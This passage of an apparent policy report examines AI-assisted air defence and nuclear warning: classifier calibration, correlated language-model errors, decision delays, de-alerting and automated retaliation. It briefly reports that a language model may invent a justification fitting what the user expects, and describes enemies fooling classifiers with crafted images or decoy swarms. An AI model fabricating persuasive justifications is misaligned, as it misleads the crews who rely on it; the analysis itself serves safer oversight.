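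If only the base rate has changed, engineers can correct the score. They multiply its odds by the new base-rate odds and divide by the old ones. Suppose that half of the objects in the training data were hostile, and the software gives a contact a score of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. In traffic with one hostile object for every 4,000 friendly ones, the corrected odds are

99 × (1 ÷ 4,000) ÷ 1 = 0.025 to 1

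so the chance of an attack is only about 2.4%. In a raid with one hostile object for every ten friendly ones, the same score would mean 91%. A screen that shows "99%" should therefore also state what base rate the score assumes.

This correction doesn't work if the objects themselves look different from those in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* cites a study in which as few as 50 labelled examples from the new conditions restored most of the lost calibration. This could help with friendly aircraft, which are easy to record. But in traffic with 4,000 friendly aircraft for each threat, a random sample of 50 contacts would include no threats about 99% of the time.

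Some contacts fit none of the categories the software was trained to recognize. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that identifies targets in radar images, considers such encounters inevitable. An ordinary classifier still divides its confidence among the known categories. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes an alternative, open set recognition, in which the software can reject an object as unknown. However, *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) explains that measures of uncertainty can fail when an unknown object closely resembles a known one. For example, the software could mistake a new civilian drone for an attack drone of similar shape and not flag it as unfamiliar. An "unfamiliar" flag is a good reason to consult another source, but a contact without a flag may still be unfamiliar.

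*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes software that classifies aircraft from short stretches of movement data and updates its answer as more arrives. When its classifiers disagree, it can show that uncertainty by assigning belief to a group, such as "bomber or airliner", instead of choosing one. It reached 88% accuracy on aircraft type and 93% on intent, but the researchers generated the data themselves.

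A single number can hide this doubt again. Suppose the software assigns 0.3 to "bomber", 0.1 to "airliner" and 0.6 to "bomber or airliner". The standard conversion to probabilities that Bhutia and colleagues describe splits the shared 0.6 equally, which makes "bomber" 60% likely:

0.3 + (0.6 ÷ 2) = 0.6

Half of that figure comes from evidence that could not distinguish a bomber from an airliner, and splitting that evidence equally between them ignores how many more airliners than bombers are flying. A display reading "bomber or airliner: undecided" would serve the crew better, because they would know to look for evidence that distinguishes the two.

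Another approach is to monitor the conditions as well as the contact. *Audited calibration under regime shift as a computational test of support-structured broadcast* (2026) simulates a system that must act or gather more evidence while one of its information channels gives misleading confidence. Versions with a separate auditor, which received a summary of current conditions and learned from past outcomes, became much better calibrated and sought more information when needed. In air defence, the summary might include whether jamming is under way. Learning from outcomes would be harder, because a crew may never find out what a distant contact was.

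### Shared sources, persuasive summaries and deception

A learned system can turn one set of readings into several outputs that look like separate evidence. Bhutia and colleagues' software uses its estimate of an aircraft's type to help judge the aircraft's intent, so "bomber" and "hostile" on a screen would not be independent pieces of evidence. Probasco and colleagues also warn that a single sensor can supply so much of the data that both people and computers give it too much weight. Displays should therefore group outputs by the physical sensor or informant behind them, so that five outputs from one radar appear as one source.

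Adding more models does little to fix this. By the earlier formula for correlated observations, the three language models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* are worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters:

3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models shared more errors if they came from the same developer or used the same base architecture, so a buyer should at least avoid combining such models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but it was impossible to tell which one from the votes. Disagreement among models is therefore a good reason to consult an outside source, though a system that skips this step because its models agree has only a weak reason for doing so.

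Language models also let a warning system explain its labels in fluent prose, which can make a wrong label more convincing. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's prediction, whether or not it was correct. Probasco and colleagues add that a language model may invent a justification that fits what the user expects.

A safer summary would present readings rather than a case for a conclusion. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical decisions, distinguishes support that recommends an action from support that helps people put the information together. Hutchins and colleagues similarly distinguished "command" displays from "status" displays, which show the reasons. For a warning crew, each statement in a summary should be traceable to a measurement, with its source and age. This applies equally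 to evidence against firing, because a model can invent a case for either side.

An enemy can also manipulate the inputs. Sargeant and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the uncertainty estimates in their scheme, but in war an enemy will try to. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* describes a method that rejected many, but not all, of the images designed to fool a classifier. If an attacker fools the classifier into a confident "friendly" label, a pause triggered by uncertainty will not start.

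An attacker could also exploit the delay by sending a dozen cheap, ambiguous-looking drones to keep the controller and the second officer busy, and hiding a missile among them. The procedure therefore needs a limit on how many checks can run at once and a rule for which contacts to check first. It should also favour checks that are hard to pass by deception. An attacker can fairly easily make an aircraft fly like an airliner, but the aircraft can't respond to an instruction the controller has just chosen unless that instruction is heard.

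### Judging interim steps

A crew or government can take precautions while it waits, but some may make the crisis worse. *AI and Military Decision-Making*, a June 2026 commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, proposes four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning. Can others see the response? Can the decision-makers reverse it if the assessment changes? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow their options before they understand what is happening?

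Phua argues that a reasonable precaution can change the situation leaders are trying to interpret. A deployment meant to keep options open may look to the other side like preparation for an attack. The other side responds, and the first side then reacts to that response as well as to the original warning. Phua uses China's 2024 exercises around Taiwan to show that a military movement can be read in many ways, and accepts that AI did not cause that crisis. The mechanism is plausible, but the commentary offers no evidence that AI warnings have already had this effect.

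Applied to air defence, the questions separate steps that otherwise look similar:

| Interim step | Visible to others? | Reversible? | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask another radar site | No | Yes | Uses time |
| Prepare a locked launcher | Barely | Yes | Little, if the lock works |
| Move people into shelters | Yes, locally | Yes | People may ignore later alarms |
| Warn the contact by radio | Yes | Partly | May commit the crew to act if nobody answers |
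| Point a fire-control radar at it | Yes, to military pilots | Only until the pilot reacts | The pilot may shoot |
| Send fighters to look | Yes | Mostly | Puts more friendly aircraft at risk of misidentification |
| Accuse a government in public | Yes | Hardly | Makes it harder to back down |

The fire-control radar shows why reversibility and visibility have to be considered together. A crew can switch the radar off in a second, but in 2003 an American pilot responded to a Patriot radar by firing a missile at it. The naval experts who advised Morrison and colleagues also considered warnings and radar illumination provocative, and thought commanders might sensibly refrain from using them.

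Some steps work only if people notice them, such as a radio warning to a pilot or a siren telling people to take cover. The four questions are better suited to crises between governments than to a single contact 90 seconds away, where the immediate danger may outweigh any diplomatic harm. RSIS accepts that delay is sometimes too risky. A practical rule would be to automatically start steps that are both invisible and reversible, and require a person to approve the rest.

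### Testing the procedure in exercises

The Department of Defense requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons against opponents who adapt. A test of this procedure should also find out whether its steps help or only the extra seconds do. One group of crews would use the full procedure, another would only pause for the same length of time, and a third would follow its existing rules. Any difference between the first two groups would then reflect the steps rather than the delay. *Who Thinks First?* uses a similar comparison, in which some users have to engage with a task before the AI unlocks while others wait for a comparable time.

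Instructors would insert wrong labels among ordinary contacts and keep them rare in at least some sessions, to reproduce the complacency that very accurate software can cause. They would also break the IFF equipment, jam the link to the controller, speed up contacts halfway through and let the time for a decision run out. An opposing team should know the rules and try to exploit them.

Overall accuracy would conceal too much, so the exercise should record separate rates:

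| What to count | Out of |
|---|---|
| Wrongful shots | All friendly and civilian contacts |
| Attacks missed or engaged too late | All hostile contacts |
| Right first judgements that operators kept | Cases where the operator was right and the label wrong |
| Wrong first judgements that operators corrected | Cases where the operator was wrong and the label right |
| Checks that repeated the label's error | Contacts that the software had mislabelled and a check examined |
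| Interceptions lost because of the wait | Hostile contacts that the crew delayed |
| Contacts left to the default | All contacts that needed a decision |
| Cancel orders that worked in time | All cancel orders |

The two rates for first judgements resemble those in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on how people rely on AI. Participants facing higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. The increase in deference was only a trend, but it suggests that exercises should put crews under real pressure and should not treat slower decisions as proof of better ones.

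Rare errors require a large test. If crews face 60 friendly contacts and shoot at none, the true rate of wrongful shots could still be about 5%. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, testers need about 300 friendly contacts without a wrongful shot:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

Testers need more cases if the same few crews supply all the results, because each crew's decisions resemble one another. They could collect many of the extra cases in simulators and use live exercises to check the radios, the lock and the cancel route.

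The directive requires further tests after a system changes, to make sure that the changes have not weakened critical safety features. Probasco and colleagues recommend certifying whole units repeatedly, logging how the software performs and sharing incident reports. The logs should include contacts that turned out to be harmless and that nobody fired at, because these cases show how often the checks worked.

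## Can armed forces afford to decide more slowly?

Armed forces can safely slow some decisions but not others. A government deciding whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons can wait if enough of its forces would survive an attack, whereas an interceptor launched a few seconds late may be useless. Most of the dispute concerns decisions between these extremes, where waiting could prevent forces from shooting down an airliner by mistake but could also let an attacker sink a ship.

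### The case for speed

Some threats leave no time for a pause. Active protection systems on armoured vehicles destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds, and other weapons shoot down mortar shells within seconds of detecting them. Even Jacqueline Viteznik, who proposes a legal minimum time for lethal decisions in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, would exempt both. (ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group in Washington.)

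A large raid creates the same problem for slower weapons. If 40 drones approach the coastal battery together and the commander spends five seconds on each, the decisions take

40 × 5 = 200 seconds

which is the whole decision window, with nothing left for identifying the drones or launching interceptors.

Speed also matters over a whole campaign. A longer paper from ARI, published in April 2026, argues for limits on autonomous firing but grants that the side that observes, decides and acts faster has a structural advantage. It treats jamming as the strongest argument for autonomy, because a drone that needs permission to fire is useless once the enemy jams its radio link.

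Rivals may also refuse to slow down. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military AI, accuses competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports a related argument that the United States may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

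Human judgement does not guarantee a right answer either. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and the platoon's snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

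Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at sea or in structured airspace. The shootdowns over the Gulf and Kuwait suggest that even structured airspace can be harder to interpret than this view implies.

### How an enemy exploits a predictable pause

If a force always hesitates in the same way, its enemy can plan to exploit the delay. Jerae Perez, an Army sergeant, illustrates this with an invented encounter in Small Wars Journal's *Weaponized Hesitation* (2026). Fishing boats with civilian registrations close in on a patrol craft in a coordinated formation. The watch officer can see what they are doing but doubts he has the authority to treat them as hostile, so he asks his superiors. By the time they answer, the boats have taken the space they wanted.

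The delay came from uncertainty about who had authority to act, so more sensors would not have helped. Perez accepts that a single pause may be wise, but pausing becomes a weakness when every ambiguous approach triggers the same long referral. The remedy is to decide in advance who may act and on what evidence, as air defence crews often do.

If a battery always waits 60 seconds after an alarm, an attacker flying at six miles a minute can get six miles closer during the wait. A pause that ends as soon as a check is completed or the contact speeds up is harder to exploit, but an attacker can still prolong it by imitating a harmless aircraft for as long as possible.

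Enemies can also exploit haste, because a side that fires at the first plausible target can waste its missiles on decoys. In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew the opposing team's strikes. Talbert says that team lost about half its force, though the public details are limited.

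In a June 2026 letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights if it killed allied troops or local civilians. Gallego (2026) argues that this gives adversaries a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into killing them. He cites no case of an adversary doing this, and asks whether the Pentagon has studied the possibility.

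### Which decisions can wait?

Talbert agrees that "slow can be dead" and that missile defence may have to run faster than people can think. He would add friction only where the strike is deliberate and errors are irreversible. One of his rules would stop the person who finds a target from also authorising the attack. Another would require the decision-maker to say in one sentence why this target qualifies now, and to pause if no plain reason comes to mind.

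He also identifies an error that a commander cannot catch by pausing before firing. Targeting software may discard other possible targets and explanations before the commander sees them, so the commander spends the pause re-examining the only option on the screen. Talbert therefore wants rules that require the software to show competing explanations, even if this takes longer.

If the crew delays only for ambiguous contacts, it will rarely have to pause. In the earlier worked example, the classifier flagged only about five of every 4,001 objects. But the one real threat was nearly always among those five, so the crew would delay its response to almost every real attack. The restriction is more useful in a raid, when most alarms are correct and the crew can drop the pause.

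Wrongful shots also do military harm. The F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026 could not fly the next mission, just as if Iran had shot them down. In 2003 the Air Force's response to Patriot's mistakes effectively took the batteries out of the war. If a force stops trusting its own fast defence, that defence may end up slower than one with a built-in check.

The danger grows when both sides act quickly. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, recall the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems erased about a trillion dollars in stock market value within minutes. The market recovered, but the damage from an exchange of missiles might not be reversible.

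A simple model shows how checking can shorten such a chain. One side reacts to a false alarm with a visible military step, and each step has a chance r of provoking another from the opponent. The expected number of steps, including the first, is

1 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.9, the chain averages ten steps. If checks on both sides cut r to 0.5, it averages two. Suppose only the side that took the first step checks before reacting again. The average is then

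(1 + 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 3.5

So one side can remove most of the danger without the other's cooperation. However, these probabilities are invented, and the model assumes that hesitation does not invite an attack. Supporters of faster decisions dispute that assumption.

### A legal minimum of five seconds

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences against incoming munitions.

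The number comes mainly from research on drivers taking back control of automated cars. According to ARI, people given less than about three seconds cannot form a minimal picture of the situation, and extra time helps little after about seven. For an upper limit, Viteznik cites research in which position reports about ten seconds late made it harder to identify friends and enemies. That finding concerns stale data, so it is weak evidence about the harm from a pause during which fresh data keeps arriving.

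ARI's account of the Tornado shootdown also casts doubt on the proposed five-second minimum. According to ARI, the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds, too little time to assess and override the computer, although the British inquiry put the figure at about a minute. If ten seconds was too short, five would hardly have been enough. Viteznik replies that a minimum does not fix the problem but makes a fix possible, and that commanders could set longer times.

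The exemption is a more serious weakness. Patriot's computer labelled both friendly jets shot down in 2003 as missiles, so the rule would have allowed an immediate shot at each. The delay is supposed to let people check the computer's label, but that same label would determine whether the delay applied.

If the law required only a five-second delay, a weapon in automatic mode could comply by waiting and then firing. ARI intends human approval to be the default, so the law would have to require approval as well as a delay. It should also let one five-second delay cover a whole raid, because separate delays for each of 40 drones could use up the battery's entire window.

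The five-second pause itself would usually do little harm, since an aircraft flying at 6 miles a minute covers only half a mile in that time. Viteznik concedes that the rule could still be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian weapons that fire at machine speed, but notes that American systems already have delays caused by slow networks. This reply is weak because the five seconds would add to those delays.

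A five-second delay is too long for the fastest defences and too short for most independent checks, such as a radio call to an air traffic controller. A law requiring a specific check, such as reviewing recent imagery before a planned strike, would probably prevent more errors than one requiring a fixed delay.

### Where could more minutes come from?

A force can also change the situation so that its crews have more time, or need less. The table applies four such changes to the coastal battery and the earlier worked example:

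| Change | Effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detect contacts 10 miles sooner | The window grows from 200 to 300 seconds | The battery has 78% more area to watch |
| Move away from civil routes, cutting friendly traffic by 90% | The share of correct alarms rises from 20% to 71% | The battery may have to stay near what it protects |
| Give friendly aircraft a safe corridor | An alarm inside the corridor is only about 3% likely to be right | Attackers can copy the route |
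| Halve the loss from a missed attack | Waiting becomes the best option in more cases | Shelters and armour cost money and do not protect everyone |

Earlier detection is the only one of the four that directly lengthens the decision window. The earth's curvature limits how far a radar on the surface can see. A standard approximation gives the distance in nautical miles, with the heights of the radar and target in feet:

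distance = 1.23 × (√radar height + √target height)

A ship's radar 60 feet above the water can detect a missile flying at 30 feet from about 16 nautical miles away. At 9 nautical miles a minute, the missile arrives in under two minutes. For a radar on an aircraft at 25,000 feet, the horizon for the same missile is about 200 nautical miles away, or 22 minutes of flight. A real radar might not detect so small a target at that distance, but raising the sensor can still gain far more time than speeding up the ship's software.

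Moving a ship away from civilian air traffic makes each alarm more likely to be real, so a crew that has to fire quickly is less likely to be wrong. It doesn't give the crew more time to decide. In airspace as crowded as the Gulf's in 1988, however, a ship often could not have moved clear of every civilian corridor.

Corridors for friendly military aircraft give crews advance evidence about whether an aircraft is friendly. The 3% in the table holds if 90% of friends and 10% of attackers fly in the corridor, and if the classifier's errors are unrelated to the route. If attackers learn the route and 80% of them use it, being in the corridor is almost no evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Commanders therefore need to change the routes often and make sure every pilot and battery has the new ones. They also need a procedure for damaged aircraft that cannot follow the routes.

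Protection, such as shelters, reduces the harm from a missed attack. In the earlier calculations, if waiting had an even chance of ruining the interception, it was the best option only when a missed attack was at most seven times as bad as a wrongful shot. If a missed attack is ten times as bad, the crew should fire immediately. Shelters that halve the losses would make it only five times as bad, so the crew should wait.

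A second line of defence has a similar effect. If short-range guns stop 80% of the incoming missiles that get past the first line, the average loss from holding back the ship's own long-range missiles falls by 80%. Fast automatic short-range guns can therefore give people more time to decide whether to fire at distant aircraft. But crew members may still die even if the ship survives, as happened on the USS *Stark*.

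### Ending launch on warning

Missiles that survive an attack can be launched in retaliation hours later, so a government that trusts its forces to survive does not have to act on a warning alone.

Bruce Blair and the Union of Concerned Scientists have argued that the United States should end launch on warning. A president could do this by changing the war plans, even if the missiles stayed ready to fire. A further step, often called de-alerting, would physically prevent the missiles from launching quickly, for example by locking switches in the silos or storing the warheads elsewhere. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers and 450 older missiles off alert.

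The main objection is vulnerability. In an invented example, a state has 400 warheads in silos and 900 on submarines, of which 600 are at sea. A surprise attack would destroy 90% of the silos and every submarine in port:

- Launching on warning: 400 + 600 = 1,000 warheads available
- Waiting: 40 + 600 = 640 warheads available

People who would end launch on warning consider the 640 warheads more than enough to deter an attack. Their opponents worry that an enemy might learn to find the submarines, or might see the silos as easier targets. They also point out that an early launch could destroy enemy missiles still on the ground. For a state with many submarines at sea, the case for waiting seems stronger, because launching on a false alarm could start the war that the extra 360 warheads are meant to deter. Russia keeps a larger share of its warheads on land than the United States does, so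 it would have more to lose by waiting.

Leaders and communications, as well as weapons, must survive an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. A government that plans to wait therefore needs command links that an enemy cannot easily cut.

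A separate objection to de-alerting is that a crisis could start a race to restore readiness. The Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review rejected lower alert rates partly because an enemy might attack before American forces were ready again. If both sides need 24 hours to restore their missiles, and the second side starts only when it notices the first side's preparations six hours in, the first side will be ready six hours earlier. That dangerous gap would be just as long if restoring the missiles took a week. Its length depends on how quickly each side notices and responds, so inspections could shorten it. Keeping submarines ready would also leave the first side with much less to gain.

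Changing the plans without disabling the missiles avoids this race. But other governments cannot verify the change, and a frightened president could reverse it in minutes. American policy has moved a little in this direction. In its 2022 review, the Biden administration kept the ability to launch during an attack but stated that the United States did not rely on it.

### Automated retaliation and automated threats

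The Soviet Union had another answer to the fear of losing its leaders, a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Schwartz and Horowitz explain that once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Although this left the decision to one junior officer, leaders who trusted the system had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, since retaliation would follow even if they died.

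A 2019 article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, argued that new weapons leave so little time to respond that the United States may need an automated system based on AI. Nearly all scholars, including relative optimists, see substantial risk in removing people from the decision.

Governments might also automate a launch to make their threats more believable. The logic resembles the game of chicken, in which a driver who throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this logic in September 2023 on 800 British adults, who read about a Russian invasion of Estonia set in 2030. All of them read a vague warning to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, then an explicit nuclear threat in which either President Putin would make the final decision or a computer would launch automatically.

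Of the people who read the vague warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it, compared with 56% of those who read an explicit threat. People who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the explicit threat without automation. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying Russia, at 20% compared with 10.9%.

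Two later studies, with about 1,060 members of the public and 117 members of Parliament, used milder wording that did not stress that the computer had the final say. The evidence that automation gives an advantage was somewhat inconsistent across all three studies. The public also thought that automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the politicians did not. In every version, participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, whereas a real government might doubt that the machine was switched on.

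Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but their results suggest that a leader might deliberately remove the time for second thoughts. If the threat works only because nobody can reconsider, any added delay weakens it.

### Would AI give leaders more time?

Some scholars argue the opposite, that AI could buy leaders time by making nuclear warning faster and more accurate. In the earlier example, a president could spend six of the 15 minutes of radar warning on the decision. If software cut the time for assessing the data and reaching the president from four minutes to one, and launching still took five, the president would have

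15 − 1 − 5 = 9 minutes

Faster execution could give leaders more time to decide, because they can wait longer before giving an order if they know it will take effect quickly. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, reports that automation cut the time Russia needed to retarget and launch all its missiles to 10 seconds.

Software cannot lengthen a missile's flight time, however, or enable a satellite to detect a rocket that is still under the clouds. To gain more than a few minutes, it would have to predict an attack before the launch. The Soviet Union tried something similar with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and this bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983. A modern system would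 also lack data from real nuclear wars.

Even when time is gained, the person deciding may not get to use it. Institutions may act sooner instead because, as Talbert explains, speed wins easily "when every metric rewards momentum and none rewards deliberation". They can also use the time to consult more people. Perez describes how authority moves upwards in ambiguous cases, with each layer of approval adding a delay that sensors cannot shorten. Neither writer measured how often gained time is lost in these ways, and neither was writing mainly about nuclear warning.

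AI therefore gives leaders more time only if somebody reserves that time for them. A government could do this by barring officers from presenting launch options until the radar data has arrived, however early the software produces its assessment.

### What do current rules require?

None of the three main rules sets a minimum time for a decision:

| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
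|---|---|---|
| US directive on autonomy in weapons (2023) | Weapons must allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force | The president ordered an update by early September; it is unclear whether the Pentagon issued one |
| Duty to verify targets under the laws of war (1977) | Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military | The treaty's wording is unchanged |
| US and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | People must keep control of the decision to use them | It is unclear whether the two governments have added to it |

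The White House also ordered a yearly review of the directive, its first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS. Gallego asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or AI targeting recommendations. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less worried because he expects the military to want reliable weapons.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. The directive does not guarantee this, since it permits some weapons to select and engage targets without further human action. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate autonomously, and only policy keeps a person in the decision. Commanders could therefore remove that person without buying new equipment.

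Congress has considered firmer rules. In June 2026 the Senate's draft defence bill would have barred the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also have required "appropriate levels of human judgment" when AI helps plan attacks, but according to NOTUS it did not define that judgement. Allied policies are similarly vague. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

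The duty to verify targets comes from Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own law of war manual requires feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the time available. Planners with a day to prepare a strike must therefore do much more than a crew with 20 seconds. The protocol counts defensive fire as an attack, though for fighting at sea and in the air it requires "reasonable" precautions. The duty protects civilians, so it would not have covered the Tornado's crew.

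In Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment with no means of verification, and it does not cover the warnings that lead to that decision. A president who approved a launch after three minutes, based on an AI system's assessment, would still be complying with it.
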